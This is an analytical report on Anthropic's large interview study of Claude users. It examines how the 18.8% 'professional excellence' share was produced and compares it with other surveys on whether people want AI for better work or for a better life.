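# Professional excellence and the other things Claude users want from AI

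## How Anthropic interviewed 80,508 Claude users

In December 2025, the AI company Anthropic interviewed 80,508 users of its chatbot, Claude. It published the results on 18 March 2026 in *What 81,000 people want from AI*, which groups what people wanted into nine categories. The largest was "professional excellence", with 18.8% of participants. Anthropic uses the term for people who want AI to handle routine tasks so that they can spend their time on strategy, hard problems and mastery of a profession.

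People in the study described their hopes in their own words to an AI interviewer. Claude then read the transcripts and put each person into a category, such as "professional excellence". The meaning of the 18.8% therefore depends on who answered, what the interviewer asked and how Claude sorted people.

The interviewer was a version of Claude with written instructions for holding a conversation. Anthropic (2025) wrote in *Introducing Anthropic Interviewer* that it built the tool to learn what people did with Claude's output after a chat and how they felt about it, because it could already analyse what they did inside the chat but could not see the rest. Claude first drafts an interview plan from a research goal, and human researchers edit it. Claude then holds what social scientists call semi-structured interviews, asking everyone the same main questions but choosing its follow-ups according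 to the answers. Finally, a researcher and Claude analyse the transcripts together. A semi-structured interview normally takes a trained person about an hour per respondent, so such studies tend to be small.

### Who took part

In its account of the results, Anthropic says it invited "everyone with a Claude.ai account" over one week. According to the instructions it published at the launch, on 4 December 2025, the group was slightly narrower. A pop-up invited people on the Free, Pro and Max plans who had signed up at least two weeks earlier. The interview was not available through Claude for Work, the version for organisations, or through the API, which developers use to build Claude into their own software. The participants therefore had personal accounts, although many of them talked about their jobs.

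The respondents came from 159 countries and used 70 languages. Nearly half were from North America (about 23,000) or Western Europe (about 15,000). East Asia had about 10,000, Southern and Eastern Europe 9,000, Latin America and the Caribbean 8,000, South Asia 5,000 and Sub-Saharan Africa 2,000. Central Asia's count rounds to zero thousand on Anthropic's chart, so any percentage for that region is based on few people.

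Anthropic believes this is the largest and most multilingual qualitative study ever, measuring size by number of participants. The next-largest projects it found were the USC Shoah Foundation's archive of testimonies and the World Bank's "Voices of the Poor", each with around 60,000 participants. Anthropic's interviews lasted 10 to 15 minutes each.

*Anthropic’s 81,000-User Survey Finds AI Users Chase Productivity*, a summary by the news aggregator Particle.news, gives an original total of 112,846 responses, which Anthropic filtered with Claude's help. If that is right, the filtering removed about 29% of them before the analysis began. Anthropic's main article gives only the final count of 80,508.

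Before agreeing to take part, users learned that Anthropic would use their answers for research and might publish them with identifying information removed. Anthropic de-identified all the responses before a small team of its researchers analysed them, and staff checked the quotations again by hand before publication. Anthropic's data terms for the December sessions also allow it to use the answers to improve its models and to keep the interviews for up to five years. Under the same terms, Claude could draw on a user's earlier chats during the interview if the user had switched on the Memory feature.

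The broader terms for interviews after 23 March 2026 allow Anthropic to share responses with selected outside researchers and journalists, and to combine them with summaries of how the person uses Claude. The December terms don't mention such sharing. The public received selected excerpts from the December study on a "Quote Wall", and whole conversations come from participants who kept a copy.

### The interview, question by question

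The main questions are almost word for word the same in three copies of the interview. *anthropic research subject #80,508* is a blog post by a software developer at a startup, who saw the pop-up on 9 December and saved the conversation, which did not stay in the Claude chat history. *Interview with Claude* (2025) is by a visual effects artist with ADHD, and *what the ai* is by someone who makes independent games.

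Claude first introduced itself as an AI interviewer and asked people to leave out private matters such as health details. All three talked about their mental health or ADHD anyway. Claude then asked an easy opening question about what they had last used an AI chatbot for. The developer had been writing code and rewording a social media post. The artist had been trying to find out why a privacy tool had broken the wifi on a desktop computer.

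The ranking comes from answers to the next question, which Anthropic's article gives as "If you could wave a magic wand, what would AI do for you?" In the transcripts, Claude words it slightly differently, asking what people would choose if AI could help them with anything in their life. The developer chose help with researching, organising, planning, exploring and thinking. They had several side projects, and small tasks kept piling up, so they rarely got to the part of a problem where they added the most value. This closely fits what Anthropic means by professional excellence, even if the projects were not the developer's main job.

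After the first wish, Claude asked what it would make possible, and here the conversations start to differ. Claude asked the developer what they would be free to do if AI handled all that research and planning. The developer said they wanted to be the conductor of a symphony without having to play every instrument. When Claude asked why that role mattered, the developer talked about care and quality, and about wanting AI to be a collaborator in the process, not a replacement for it.

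The artist had asked for an assistant that would read their messages and calendar, plan ahead and further their "interests, passions and career". When Claude asked about the larger hope behind this, the artist spoke of being more organised, not forgetting things, and having groceries ordered without overdrawing a bank card. Claude summed this up in its own words as freeing "mental bandwidth" for the work that mattered, and asked whether that sounded right. The artist said yes and described how hard life with ADHD was. The artist's wish had at first been partly about a career, but was now mostly for help with daily life. Claude also asked about the larger hope of the game developer, who wanted a "pair modeler" to help with the technical side of 3D art. The developer replied that it would mean working on games far more often.

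About halfway through, Claude asked for a time when AI had felt like a step towards the "vision", Anthropic's word for what a respondent most wants from AI. The developer described using Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, to add support for Apple's in-car system to an iPhone app. They had used a mode in which it researches and plans before writing anything, and had felt in control throughout. The artist had boarded a flight without starting a render, the slow computation that produces finished video frames, and had then started it from a phone. The answer didn't mention AI, so Claude asked what part AI had played. The artist said Claude Code had found the project file from a half-remembered description and started the job, a detail that a fixed questionnaire would have missed.

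The last main question was about concerns. Claude asked whether AI might develop in ways contrary to the person's vision or values, and then why that would matter to them. The developer disliked tools that need almost no input or that rewrite the user's instructions: "If I'm not driving the conversation, why am I in it?" The artist had already lost small paying jobs to AI video generators and was planning to leave the trade. People had just spent several minutes describing what they hoped for, so they answered this question with a particular wish in mind. Anthropic concedes that some may have put in less effort by then. According to Hybrid Horizons' newsletter essay on the study, *What do you want from AI?*, 97.6% gave a substantive answer about their wish and 88.1% about their concerns.

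Claude then went back to something the person had said earlier, giving them the option to finish instead. It ended by asking whether they had anything to add.

### From transcripts to percentages

A small team couldn't read 80,508 interviews closely, so Anthropic built classifiers by using Claude again, this time with a prompt to read an interview and assign it to categories.

For visions, Anthropic assigned each interview to one primary category, so the nine shares and the 1% of people who expressed no vision add up to 100%. A person who wanted AI to take over paperwork, both to do better work and to get home earlier, counted only once. Anthropic has not published how it classified the three people above. Going by its definitions, the developer looks like professional excellence, the artist like "life management" (help with organising and remembering things) and the game developer perhaps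 like "creative expression". Each of these is debatable. For example, the artist also mentioned a career, and the developer's conductor could pass for a creative wish.

Because people tended to raise several concerns, one interview could count under unreliability, job loss and privacy at once. Respondents voiced 2.3 distinct concerns on average, and the shares for the thirteen main concerns add up to about 194%. Comparing the percentages for visions and concerns therefore doesn't show whether more people worried about one thing than wished for another. For example, 18.8% is the share of people whose main wish was judged to be professional excellence, while 26.7% is the share who raised unreliability at all.

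Anthropic ran further classifiers over the same text. One rated each person's overall feeling about AI from 1 to 7, with 5 or above counting as positive. Others searched the whole interview for paired benefits and harms, such as learning and the loss of thinking skills, and recorded whether the person spoke from experience or expectation. Different classifiers can give quite different numbers for what sounds like the same thing. For example, unreliability reaches 37% when the classifier looks for it anywhere in the conversation as an obstacle to good decisions. The interview had no set question about occupation, so Claude recorded a job only where someone had mentioned one or given enough detail to infer it. Claude also picked out representative quotations.

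Anthropic's article briefly defines each category and leaves further details of the method to an appendix. It doesn't report how often the classifiers agreed with human coders. Researchers usually check the accuracy of this kind of sorting by having two readers classify the same interviews independently and counting how often they match. Anthropic did publish agreement rates for a June 2025 study of emotional conversations with Claude, in which human raters and Claude agreed 84.3% of the time on the type of conversation and 93.9% on a simpler screening question. Those classifiers did a different task, so the figures don't carry over to the nine visions, but they suggest that agreement varies with the difficulty of the judgement. Identifying a person's one main wish in a wandering conversation is probably among the harder judgements.

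### Three related studies

Anthropic has three other studies that bear on the same questions, and they differ in whom they reached and what they asked.

Anthropic published the pilot on 4 December 2025, the day the public interviews opened. It recruited 1,250 professionals through crowdworker platforms, websites where people do small paid tasks, and required them to have another main job. A thousand came from the general workforce, with education (17%), computing (16%) and arts and media (14%) as the largest groups. The rest were 125 scientists and 125 creative professionals. The pilot interviews were about work, whereas the December study asked about life as a whole. Participants also filled in a survey, and with their consent Anthropic released all the transcripts, so outsiders can redo the analysis. Anthropic cautions that the sample was mostly Western and that people may answer differently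 when an AI is asking them about AI.

Anthropic published *What 81,000 people told us about the economics of AI*, by Maxim Massenkoff and Saffron Huang, in April 2026. Massenkoff and Huang reused the December transcripts, running new classifiers over them to infer people's occupations, their career stage (possible for about half of them) and whether they saw their own job as under threat from AI. They compared the results with "observed exposure", Anthropic's measure of the share of an occupation's tasks for which people already use Claude.

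Claude also scored how much more productive people seemed to be, from 1 to 7. A score of 1 means less productive, 2 means no change, and 3 or higher means a gain, so an average of 4 would be a gain even though it is the midpoint of the scale. Someone who had finished four hours' work in half the time scored 5, and someone who had built a website in days instead of months scored 7. Massenkoff and Huang warn that some of the inferences could be wrong because the interviewer had not asked about many of these things directly, and they recommend checking the findings with structured surveys.

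Anthropic soon followed with a structured survey of its own, the Economic Index Survey, which it launched in April 2026. It reported the first results in June. The survey invited a random sample of Claude users and asked about their jobs, including what share of their tasks AI could do now and what share they expected it to do in a year. Anthropic linked the answers to how respondents used Claude, through a system meant to protect their privacy. It sampled up to 20 sessions per person from mid-May to early June and excluded anyone with fewer than five, which left about 9,700 respondents.

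The link to usage lets Anthropic compare people who mostly hand Claude a whole task with little further input (automation) to people who mostly work through a task with it (augmentation). The respondents are very different from typical workers, though. Roughly 30% work in computer and mathematical occupations, compared with 4% of US workers, and 23% are managers, compared with 7%. Only 12% are women.

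## What the users said they wanted from AI

The nine visions and their shares are Anthropic's, with its definitions in plainer words. Each person counts only once.

| Vision | Share | What people wanted |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Professional excellence | 18.8% | AI takes the routine tasks, so that the person can do more valuable and meaningful work and master their profession |
| Personal transformation | 13.7% | AI acts as a guide, coach or companion for personal growth, emotional wellbeing or better health |
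| Life management | 13.5% | AI keeps track of schedules, plans and errands, so that the person has less to hold in their head |
| Time freedom | 11.1% | Less time goes on work and chores, and more on family, friends, hobbies, travel and rest |
| Financial independence | 9.7% | AI helps the person earn or invest enough to be financially secure |
| Societal transformation | 9.4% | AI helps solve problems such as disease, poverty, inequality and climate change, for everyone's benefit |
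| Entrepreneurship | 8.7% | AI helps the person start and grow a business, sometimes doing alone what used to take a team |
| Learning and growth | 8.4% | AI works as a personal teacher, for new skills, hard subjects or plain curiosity |
| Creative expression | 5.6% | AI helps turn ideas for art, games, music, films or books into finished work |
| No vision | about 1% | The person did not express a wish |

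Most of these categories depend far more on what people hoped to gain than on the task they wanted AI to do. Suppose an accountant wants AI to match invoices with payments. If they would use the time saved to advise clients on harder questions, their answer fits professional excellence. If they would go home at five to see their children, it fits time freedom. If they hope to open their own firm, it fits entrepreneurship, and if they hope to live off investments, it fits financial independence. The answer to the follow-up question about what the wish would make possible could therefore decide the category.

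### What professional excellence means

Anthropic illustrates the top category with a healthcare worker in the United States who gets 100 to 150 text messages a day from doctors and nurses. Documentation used to take up much of the worker's mental effort. Since they started using AI, that pressure has gone, and they have more patience with nurses and more time to explain things to family members. The worker presumably means patients' families. If they meant their own, the quotation would fit the time freedom category at least as well.

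In this example, AI takes over a routine task, and the worker puts the freed attention back into the same job. The "strategic work" in Anthropic's definition suggests something like management consulting, but the healthcare worker became more patient and explained more. "Higher-value" work therefore seems to include whatever part of a job most needs the person, even if it isn't strategic or technically difficult.

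In Anthropic's definition of "professional excellence", the professional is the human, and AI does the parts of the job that need that person least. The definition doesn't require the AI to have an expert's ability, or any other particular level of ability. Depending on the job, a system that reliably wrote up notes might be enough.

Some interviewees valued AI for its expertise. For example, an American academic compared it to a faculty colleague who "knows a lot" and never gets tired. But none of the nine categories is specifically for people who want expert AI. Someone who wants AI to find a cure for cancer probably falls under societal transformation, while someone who wants a brilliant physics tutor falls under learning and growth. So none of the nine shares, including the 18.8%, is an estimate of how many users want expert-level AI.

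People can also confuse professional excellence with the wish to do expert work without being an expert. An entrepreneur in Cameroon said AI had brought them to a professional level in cybersecurity, marketing, project management and UX design (planning how people will use a product). They live in what they called a "tech-disadvantaged country" and can't risk many failures. They said finding a payment platform that worked in their region would have taken a month, and AI did it in 30 seconds. Anthropic put this quotation under entrepreneurship.

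The healthcare worker wanted to make more use of skills they already had, while the entrepreneur needed four sets of skills that they would otherwise have had to learn or hire. In Anthropic's April analysis of the economic answers, someone described themselves as "a non tech guy" who was now a full-stack developer, a programmer who builds both the visible part of an application and the systems behind it. The entrepreneur and the developer were judging their own level, and an experienced security engineer or programmer might disagree with them.

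### A plurality of under one in five

Professional excellence was the most common main wish, held by about 15,100 people. About 65,400 others, more than four in five of the total, had a different main wish or none.

Professional excellence leads personal transformation by 5.1 percentage points, or roughly 4,100 people. Second and third place are only 0.2 points apart, or about 160 people, so they could easily swap if Claude classified a few interviews differently. The order also depends on how Anthropic defined the categories. For example, financial independence and entrepreneurship both often involve earning money, and a single category for both would have almost tied for first with 18.4%.

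However, the 18.8% leaves out people who wanted professional excellence as their second or third wish. The Economic Index Survey gives a rough idea of how much difference this could make. In its last question, Anthropic (2026) asked people to "dream big" about what an economy shaped by AI might look like in ten years, and a classifier could tag each answer with several themes. Over half of respondents hoped for some version of meaningful work alongside AI, just over half hoped AI would automate the tedious parts of their jobs, and about a third hoped people would share widely in the economic gains.

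The first two themes closely resemble the two parts of professional excellence, at around three times the share, but they are broader. The theme of meaningful work also includes hopes that careers will still matter and that new industries will create jobs. The automation theme includes people who want more free time, whom the December classifier would probably have put under time freedom. People were also describing a whole economy rather than their own lives. The survey suggests that many more than 18.8% of users would like AI to take over tedious work, but it doesn't show how many of them would put better work first.

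### What people in different jobs said

Anthropic's article on the interviews doesn't break the visions down by occupation, so it doesn't show whether, for example, lawyers wanted professional excellence more often than nurses or electricians did. The quotations here are only illustrations.

A person's job seems to be a poor guide to what they want from AI. Anthropic quotes a software engineer in Mexico under time freedom, one in Poland under societal transformation and one in France under creative expression. A lawyer in India talked about reading *Hamlet* and learning trigonometry after years of fearing Shakespeare and maths, and the published quotation has nothing about legal work.

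Anthropic's April analysis has more quotations about work itself, although it doesn't sort them by vision. An accountant had built a tool that cut a financing task from two hours to 15 minutes. This fits the first part of professional excellence, but the quotation ends before the accountant says how they used the time saved. A lawyer had given AI very specific rules for reading a legal document and complained that it "diverges every time". The lawyer apparently wanted to hand over a routine task but couldn't.

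The definition of professional excellence doesn't require a degree or a licence. For example, a customer service representative used AI to save time by basing a new reply on an earlier one. If they wanted that time for customers with harder problems, this would be professional excellence just as the healthcare worker's case is.

Other people outside the professions talked about work beyond their current jobs. A delivery driver was setting up an online business with Claude's help, and a landscaper was making a music app. Someone in Chile who had owned a butcher's shop for more than 20 years had touched a computer only two or three times before starting a new venture with AI. They told the interviewer that they had started for the money but now mostly wanted to see the venture working and helping people.

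A tentative guess from these few cases is that office workers want AI to handle part of their job, while manual workers want it to help them move into a different one. This would make some sense, since a chatbot can draft an accountant's report but can't deliver a parcel. The evidence is thin, though, because Anthropic chose the quotations and only a handful are from manual workers.

### The other eight wishes

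Personal transformation is the most mixed of the nine categories. About 24% of the people in it wanted AI to think and work things through with, which Anthropic calls cognitive partnership. Another 21% wanted support with mental health, 8% wanted help with physical health, and 5% wanted a romantic connection with AI. At least 42% wanted something else. The category's definition also covers self-understanding, changes in behaviour and companionship.

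The 5% who wanted romance are about 0.7% of all participants, or some 550 people. The cognitive partnership group is nearly five times as large. It is also closer to professional excellence than the name "personal transformation" suggests, because someone who wants a partner for thinking through hard problems at work could plausibly belong in either category. Anthropic's example is more personal, describing a respondent in Hungary who had watched AI demonstrate emotional intelligence and could then behave the same way with other people.

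Life management covers the administrative side of living. A manager in Denmark thought AI would give them back "undivided attention" if it really took over the mental load. Many people in this category had trouble with executive function, the mental skills used to plan, start and finish things. They described AI as external support for memory and follow-through. Their difficulty was lasting, unlike the healthcare worker's pile of paperwork, and AI helped make up for it.

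Time freedom has the simplest example, the software engineer in Mexico who, with AI's help, can leave work on time, pick up their children from school, feed them and play with them. This wish seems to have shaped how some of the press read the study. The Next Web's *The largest AI survey ever reveals what humans actually want* describes the most common answer as "something closer to" wanting one's life back. That describes time freedom, which came fourth, better than the category that came first.

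Financial independence overlaps with entrepreneurship, but in this category the business matters mainly for the money. An entrepreneur in Honduras imagined relaxing while AI, acting as an extension of themselves, did the work and built the wealth. The Cameroonian entrepreneur wanted to compete in a market. Anthropic put the two in different categories because they wanted different things from their businesses.

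The societal transformation category covers wishes for other people, most often about health. People wanted AI to catch cancer earlier, speed up drug discovery or give more people access to care. Many had lost relatives, lived with a chronic illness or seen someone close to them diagnosed late or wrongly. The software engineer in Poland has a daughter with a neural disorder and hoped that faster progress would lead to a cure. Anthropic defines this category as a wish for human flourishing "rather than personal gain", but the two are hard to separate in such cases.

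Education was the next most common subject in this group. People in low- and middle-income countries often hoped AI could make the quality of children's schooling depend less on their family's wealth. They mentioned teacher shortages and the price of private tutors. Others in the group hoped AI would free people from drudgery, repair broken institutions or deal with global crises.

The learning and growth category is the more personal version of the hopes about education, although the learner isn't always the respondent. A parent in Australia used AI as a tutor and curriculum expert to prepare materials for their eldest child, and his school then graded him above standard or better in every subject. The example for creative expression, the smallest category, is the software engineer in France, who before AI spent three years making a game and had to scale back their ambitions for it.

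### How wishes differed between regions

Anthropic calls wishes such as professional excellence "nearly universal" and finds the clearest regional differences in the other categories. Broadly, people in richer regions, where AI is more present in daily life, more often wanted help managing a complicated life. People in poorer regions more often wanted AI to open up opportunities.

Wanting help with life management was particularly common in North America and Oceania. One person described their problem as "cognitive scarcity rather than time poverty", meaning that they ran out of attention before they ran out of time. A healthcare professional in the United States was at the height of their career, making decisions that deeply affected other people, while also caring for dying parents. An entrepreneur in the creative industries wanted the kind of assistant the head of a large bank would hire,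 who would notice what needed doing and take care of it before it became a problem.

Entrepreneurship was more popular in Africa, South and Central Asia, the Middle East, and Latin America and the Caribbean. People there saw AI as a way to start a business without the money, staff or infrastructure it would normally take. An entrepreneur in Uganda said funding is very hard to get outside the US or UK, so their only real chance was to build a technology that works. Another, in Uzbekistan, saw a need for IT services but no market yet, and wanted to create one.

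Learning was the main wish of 14% of people in Central Asia and 13% in South Asia, compared with 8% worldwide. The Central Asian figure is less reliable because it represents at most about 70 people. Users in these regions described education as a way out of poverty and said teachers and knowledge were hard to reach or too expensive.

East Asia doesn't fit the split between rich and poor well. It had the highest share of any region for personal transformation (19%, against 13.7% worldwide) and for financial independence (15%, against 9.7%). With around 10,000 participants, these differences are unlikely to be due to chance. The region includes Japan and South Korea, so its high share for financial independence isn't what one would expect if money were mainly a concern of poorer countries.

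Family obligations may partly explain the gap. Anthropic noticed that East Asian users often connected financial independence with duties to their parents. One Korean user wanted money to provide for their parents' retirement and keep the people they loved happy, more than to spend on themselves. Anthropic doesn't report how many people said this, so it's unclear how much of the gap family duty explains.

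## Two readings of the answers: better work or a better life

The news aggregator Particle.news concluded from Anthropic's study that AI users "chase productivity", while The Next Web concluded from the same nine percentages that they want their lives back. On the better-work reading, people like at least the best parts of their jobs and want AI to handle the rest. On the better-life reading, work mostly gets in the way, and people want AI to give them more time, money and attention for everything else. Anthropic leans towards the better-life reading, writing that most of the users' visions for AI come down to wanting it to help people "live better, not simply work faster".

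### The case for better work

Professional excellence ranked first among the answers, although the interview wasn't about work. Claude also asked about the larger hope behind a wish, which gave anyone who really wanted to go home earlier a clear chance to say so. Anthropic describes the wish for better work as "not escaping work, but getting more out of it".

The pilot interviews with 1,250 professionals give more detail, although they were only about work. Anthropic found that people in the general workforce wanted to delegate routine tasks and keep the ones that defined their professional identity. Some interviewees put the time they saved back into their work, or hoped to. A pastor hoped AI would save time on administration, "which will free me up to be with the people". Among the creative professionals, a social media manager could now concentrate on filming and editing, their favourite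 parts of the job. A photographer whose turnaround had dropped from 12 weeks to about 3 was making edits they might earlier have missed or had no time for.

Anthropic gives no percentage for this finding, and people had different reasons for keeping a task for themselves. More than half of the general workforce (55%) felt anxious about what AI would do to their future, and a quarter of those had set limits on their own use of it. One educator, for example, always wrote their own lesson plans, which could have been out of love for the craft or to protect themselves.

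The scientists in the pilot don't fit the pattern very well, because they wanted a research partner as well as help with paperwork. Of these scientists, 91% wanted more help from AI in their research, and most wanted it at every stage, from critiquing experiments to running analyses. Many hoped for an AI that could come up with new scientific ideas, which is a central part of a scientist's job.

Rules barred some lawyers, accountants and healthcare workers in the pilot from using AI. They expected the rules to change, and expected to automate many of their tasks once that happened. This suggests that some demand for AI at work doesn't yet show up in how people use it, though people can expect to automate a task without wanting to.

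Anthropic also reports that 48% of interviewees had considered moving their careers towards managing and overseeing AI systems, and away from direct technical work. This gives limited support to the "better work" reading, since these people pictured themselves in a different job rather than with more free time. But a communications professional who expected to end up prompting and quality-controlling AI also believed that AI would take over most of their present job, which sounds more like resignation than ambition. Overseeing AI may also mean giving up the tasks that people said they wanted to keep, as when a translator spends all day checking machine translations and does little translating.

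### Which tasks workers want to hand over

*Future of Work with AI Agents* (Shao, Zope and colleagues, 2025), a study from outside Anthropic, surveyed 1,500 US workers in 104 occupations between January and May 2025. It covered 844 tasks, and workers rated only tasks from their own occupation. They rated how much they would want AI to do each task if it could do it completely, from 1 (not at all) to 5 (entirely). Before answering, they had to think about how much they enjoyed the task and whether they might lose their job if it were automated.

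Even so, the average rating was above the midpoint of 3 for 46.1% of the tasks. Strong feelings were rare, with about 7% of tasks averaging 4 or more and about 6% averaging 2 or less. When workers gave a task at least a 3, the most common reason, in 69.4% of cases, was that automating it would free up their time for high-value work. Workers could give several reasons, and repetitiveness and better quality came next at 46.6% each. The top reason closely matches Anthropic's definition of professional excellence, and it comes from a different sample at least half a year earlier. But the questions were about tasks at work, so the answers don't show how many of these people would rather have spent the time at home.

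Workers were less keen to hand over tasks they enjoyed, though the correlation was modest (−0.28, where −1 would be a perfect inverse relationship). Resistance was greatest in arts, design and media, where workers were positive about automating only 17.1% of tasks. One wanted AI to make the workflow less tedious but added, "No content creation." In 47 of the 104 occupations, workers most often wanted an equal partnership with AI. They also tended to want a larger role in a task than AI experts thought it required.

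Workers are also more eager to hand over tasks that feel pointless to them. In *Will AI Agents Free Us From Meaningless Work?*, Ghia, Ranjit and colleagues (2026) had 202 US workers rate 171 tasks on statements such as "If I stopped doing this task, nothing important would change", adapted from the anthropologist David Graeber's theory of "bullshit jobs". For each standard deviation by which a task felt more pointless, the wish to hand it to AI rose by 0.39 points on a five-point scale. One nurse found ordering and interpreting diagnostic tests highly purposeful, but recording patients' information and vital signs less meaningful. The healthcare worker in Anthropic's study was similarly glad to be rid of documentation.

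Whether a task is pointless depends on who is doing it, though. Drafting and reviewing legal documents scored high for pointlessness, but many lawyers would call that work their craft. What counts as "routine" in Anthropic's definition presumably also depends on the person.

Software developers are an interesting case because AI is so good at a central part of their job. *To Copilot and Beyond* (Choudhuri, Bird and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 860 developers at Microsoft, who wanted AI to take over the work surrounding their craft but "never the craft itself". *You Shall Not Pass!* (Choudhuri, Bird and colleagues, 2026), a study of 448 Microsoft developers, found that most accepted AI producing work under their oversight. They were least willing to give it autonomy over design, work with other people and tasks they identified with, but were more willing to let it make decisions when tasks were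 more demanding. One developer in *AI Where It Matters* (2025) said, "I do not want AI to handle writing code for me," because that was the part they enjoyed.

Unfortunately, AI may take over more than the boring parts of work. The AI experts Shao and colleagues consulted in early 2025 already thought AI could do most of a computer programmer's tasks entirely on its own. *Are We Automating the Joy Out of Work?* (Ranjit, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) used patents to estimate which tasks AI was likely to affect across occupations, and had workers rate how meaningful 171 tasks were. A language model then extended the ratings to about 10,000 tasks. The tasks AI was likely to affect scored higher on creativity, happiness and freedom, while the other tasks scored higher on relationships and in-person contact.

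The differences were often small, since Ranjit and colleagues counted any difference above 0.1 points on a five-point scale. The result for creativity also disappeared when they used only the human ratings. Still, their work is a reason not to assume that AI will take the drudgery and leave the good parts just because workers would like it to.

All these studies cover only the workplace. Wheeler, Rammouz and colleagues (2026), in *What to Delegate, What to Preserve*, compared work with the rest of life, so their survey is more useful for choosing between the two readings. Between April and July 2026, they asked 289 US adults with experience of AI to rate nine tasks each, one from each of nine areas of life. On a scale from 0 (AI does none of the task) to 4 (all of it), people wanted the most automation in travel (2.40) and communication (2.37). Work came sixth, at 1.96. People wanted AI to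 do the entire task in 25.3% of communication cases but only 11.1% of workplace ones.

Yet they would pay the most for AI at work, a median of $8.99 a month, compared with $5 in most other areas and $2 for mental health and emotional support. This may be partly because work brings in money. But together the figures suggest that people want AI to largely take over their errands, while at work they want valuable help with tasks they will keep doing themselves.

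Wheeler and colleagues also asked whether people worried that automating a task would make life less exciting or fulfilling. Those who worried more wanted slightly less automation. Each extra point of worry on a five-point scale was associated with about 0.08 points less desired automation, whereas each extra point of trust in the AI was associated with 0.47 points more. So when people want to keep doing a task themselves, distrust of the AI may often be a bigger reason than attachment to the task.

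### The case for a better life

Anthropic bases the better-life reading on what people said after their first answer. Many began by talking about productivity, but when Claude asked what they hoped it would make possible, other priorities came up. In Anthropic's example, a wish for AI to automate e-mails turned out to be a wish for more time with family.

A white-collar worker in Colombia told Claude that AI made them more efficient at work. The previous Tuesday, it had let them "cook with my mother instead of finishing tasks". A freelancer in Japan wanted to use less brain power on clients' problems and have time to read more books. If Claude had stopped at its first question, both answers might well have counted towards professional excellence, so the follow-up probably made the work categories smaller. Anthropic says many people began with work and then described wanting a better life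 outside it, but doesn't give a number.

The follow-up question didn't always lead people to talk about life outside work. The developer who wrote *anthropic research subject #80,508* answered it by talking about conducting a symphony, as a way of describing better work. Even when Claude asked in *what the ai* what help with 3D art would "open up in your life", the respondent wanted to make more games.

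In *My interview with the Claude AI Interviewer*, another respondent, @austegard.com, described two wishes. The "grand" one was for a "co-brain" like Jarvis, the AI assistant in the *Iron Man* films, which would remember all their ideas. The "mundane" one was for AI to restock the fridge, do the dishes and fold the laundry. Claude focused on Jarvis and asked, "What's the larger hope or vision behind wanting that kind of intellectual companion?" The respondent wanted to supercharge their own abilities and connect ideas that they would otherwise lose to a poor memory. Because Claude chose Jarvis, the conversation never returned to the chores, the wish that best fitted the better-life reading.

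People who publish their interview with an AI are unlikely to be typical, so we can't use these transcripts to estimate how common each kind of answer was. But they do show that the follow-up question left people free to keep talking about their work or projects.

Hybrid Horizons makes the better-life case much more forcefully than Anthropic does, arguing that people "described wanting their lives back" from workplaces and institutions that had overloaded them for decades. One of its examples is the healthcare worker who used to struggle with documentation, but Anthropic uses the same person to illustrate professional excellence. The example fits both readings, since making a job less exhausting improves both the work and the worker's life.

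The essay also describes 80,000 people as saying the same thing "unprompted", shortly after explaining that the interviewer pressed them on what productivity would give them. Its diagnosis of overloaded institutions may still be right, but the study can't do much to confirm it because the interview had no set question about where people's burdens came from.

A more basic problem with saying that people want to live better is that almost any wish fits. A surgeon who wants less paperwork and more time for difficult operations also wants a better life, since work takes up so much of it. If better work counts as part of living better, no answer in the study could have counted against Anthropic's reading. That reading is testable only if "a better life" means something narrower, such as a better life outside one's job. The published percentages allow a rough test of that version.

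### Adding up the nine categories

Anthropic divides the visions into broader groups. It puts "roughly a third" under making room for life, "another quarter" under better work and "about a fifth" under becoming someone better. A smaller share want to make something or fix the world. The exact sums below come from adding up the nine shares.

| Group | Visions | Share | People |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
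| Making room for life | Life management (13.5%), time freedom (11.1%), financial independence (9.7%) | 34.3% | about 27,600 |
| Doing better work | Professional excellence (18.8%), entrepreneurship (8.7%) | 27.5% | about 22,100 |
| Becoming someone better | Personal transformation (13.7%), learning and growth (8.4%) | 22.1% | about 17,800 |
| Making something or fixing the world | Societal transformation (9.4%), creative expression (5.6%) | 15.0% | about 12,100 |

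Professional excellence is the largest single category, but it is not in the largest group. It makes up about two-thirds of the better-work group, whose only other category is entrepreneurship. The three middle-sized categories in the making-room-for-life group together exceed the better-work group by 6.8 percentage points. It is therefore accurate to say either that work came first, based on the ranking of categories, or that life did, based on the groups.

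Neither group is close to a majority. Anthropic gets to "most" of the visions only by adding the people who wanted to become someone better, which brings the total to 56.4%. Including them seems fair for someone who wants help with their mental health or wants to understand *Hamlet*. It's less clear for someone who is learning a programming language to get a job, or who wants a partner for thinking through problems at work.

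The order of the two largest groups also depends on where financial independence is counted. Anthropic's definition includes generating income and building a business, which sounds a lot like work. Counting it under better work would raise that group to 37.2% and leave making room for life at 24.6%. One could also argue for moving entrepreneurship to making room for life, because many entrepreneurs may want a business mainly for the security it brings. That would put making room for life at 43.0% and better work at 18.8%.

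Anthropic's own grouping is sensible, and probably better than either alternative. But moving one debatable category reverses the lead, so the lead isn't strong evidence about what people want most. The sums are better evidence that both wishes are common.

### People who want both

A software engineer in the United States used AI to cut a 173-day process to 3 days. For them, the most meaningful part was "the freedom to grow my career without sacrificing time with loved ones". This is a wish for both better work and a better life. December's sorting allowed only one label per answer, so it could count this wish under career or loved ones, but not both.

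The Economic Index Survey of June 2026 avoids this problem because an answer to its question about the economy in ten years could count under several themes. Over half of respondents hoped for meaningful work alongside AI, and just over half hoped that AI would automate tedious work. Anthropic links the hope for automation to more free time and more room for meaning outside work.

Since the first two shares add up to more than 100%, some people must have expressed both hopes. The overlap is at least the sum of the two shares minus 100%, and at most the smaller share. For example, if the shares were 55% and 51%, between 6% and 51% of people would have expressed both. Anthropic reports how common each theme was but not how often they occurred together, so the actual overlap could be almost anywhere between the minimum and the maximum.

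Wheeler and colleagues do report an overlap for a similar pair of wishes. When people described how they wanted AI to carry out a task, 66.2% of the answers included a request for help or collaboration, and 48.0% included a request for AI to do the task itself. By the same arithmetic, between 14.2% and 48.0% must have included both. The actual figure was 25.6%, so treating collaboration and automation as mutually exclusive would have misdescribed about a quarter of the answers. One person, for example, wanted AI to find and coordinate times for an appointment but to "ask for my approval before confirming".

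The June question was about the economy and came at the end of a survey about jobs, so we would expect people to talk about work. Just over half still brought up tedious tasks and free time. The December question was about anything in a person's life, and professional excellence still came first. Each wish was prominent even when the wording of the question favoured the other, so it seems unlikely that either is just a polite way of expressing the other. However, the June theme doesn't separate people who mainly wanted free time from those who mainly wanted less drudgery.

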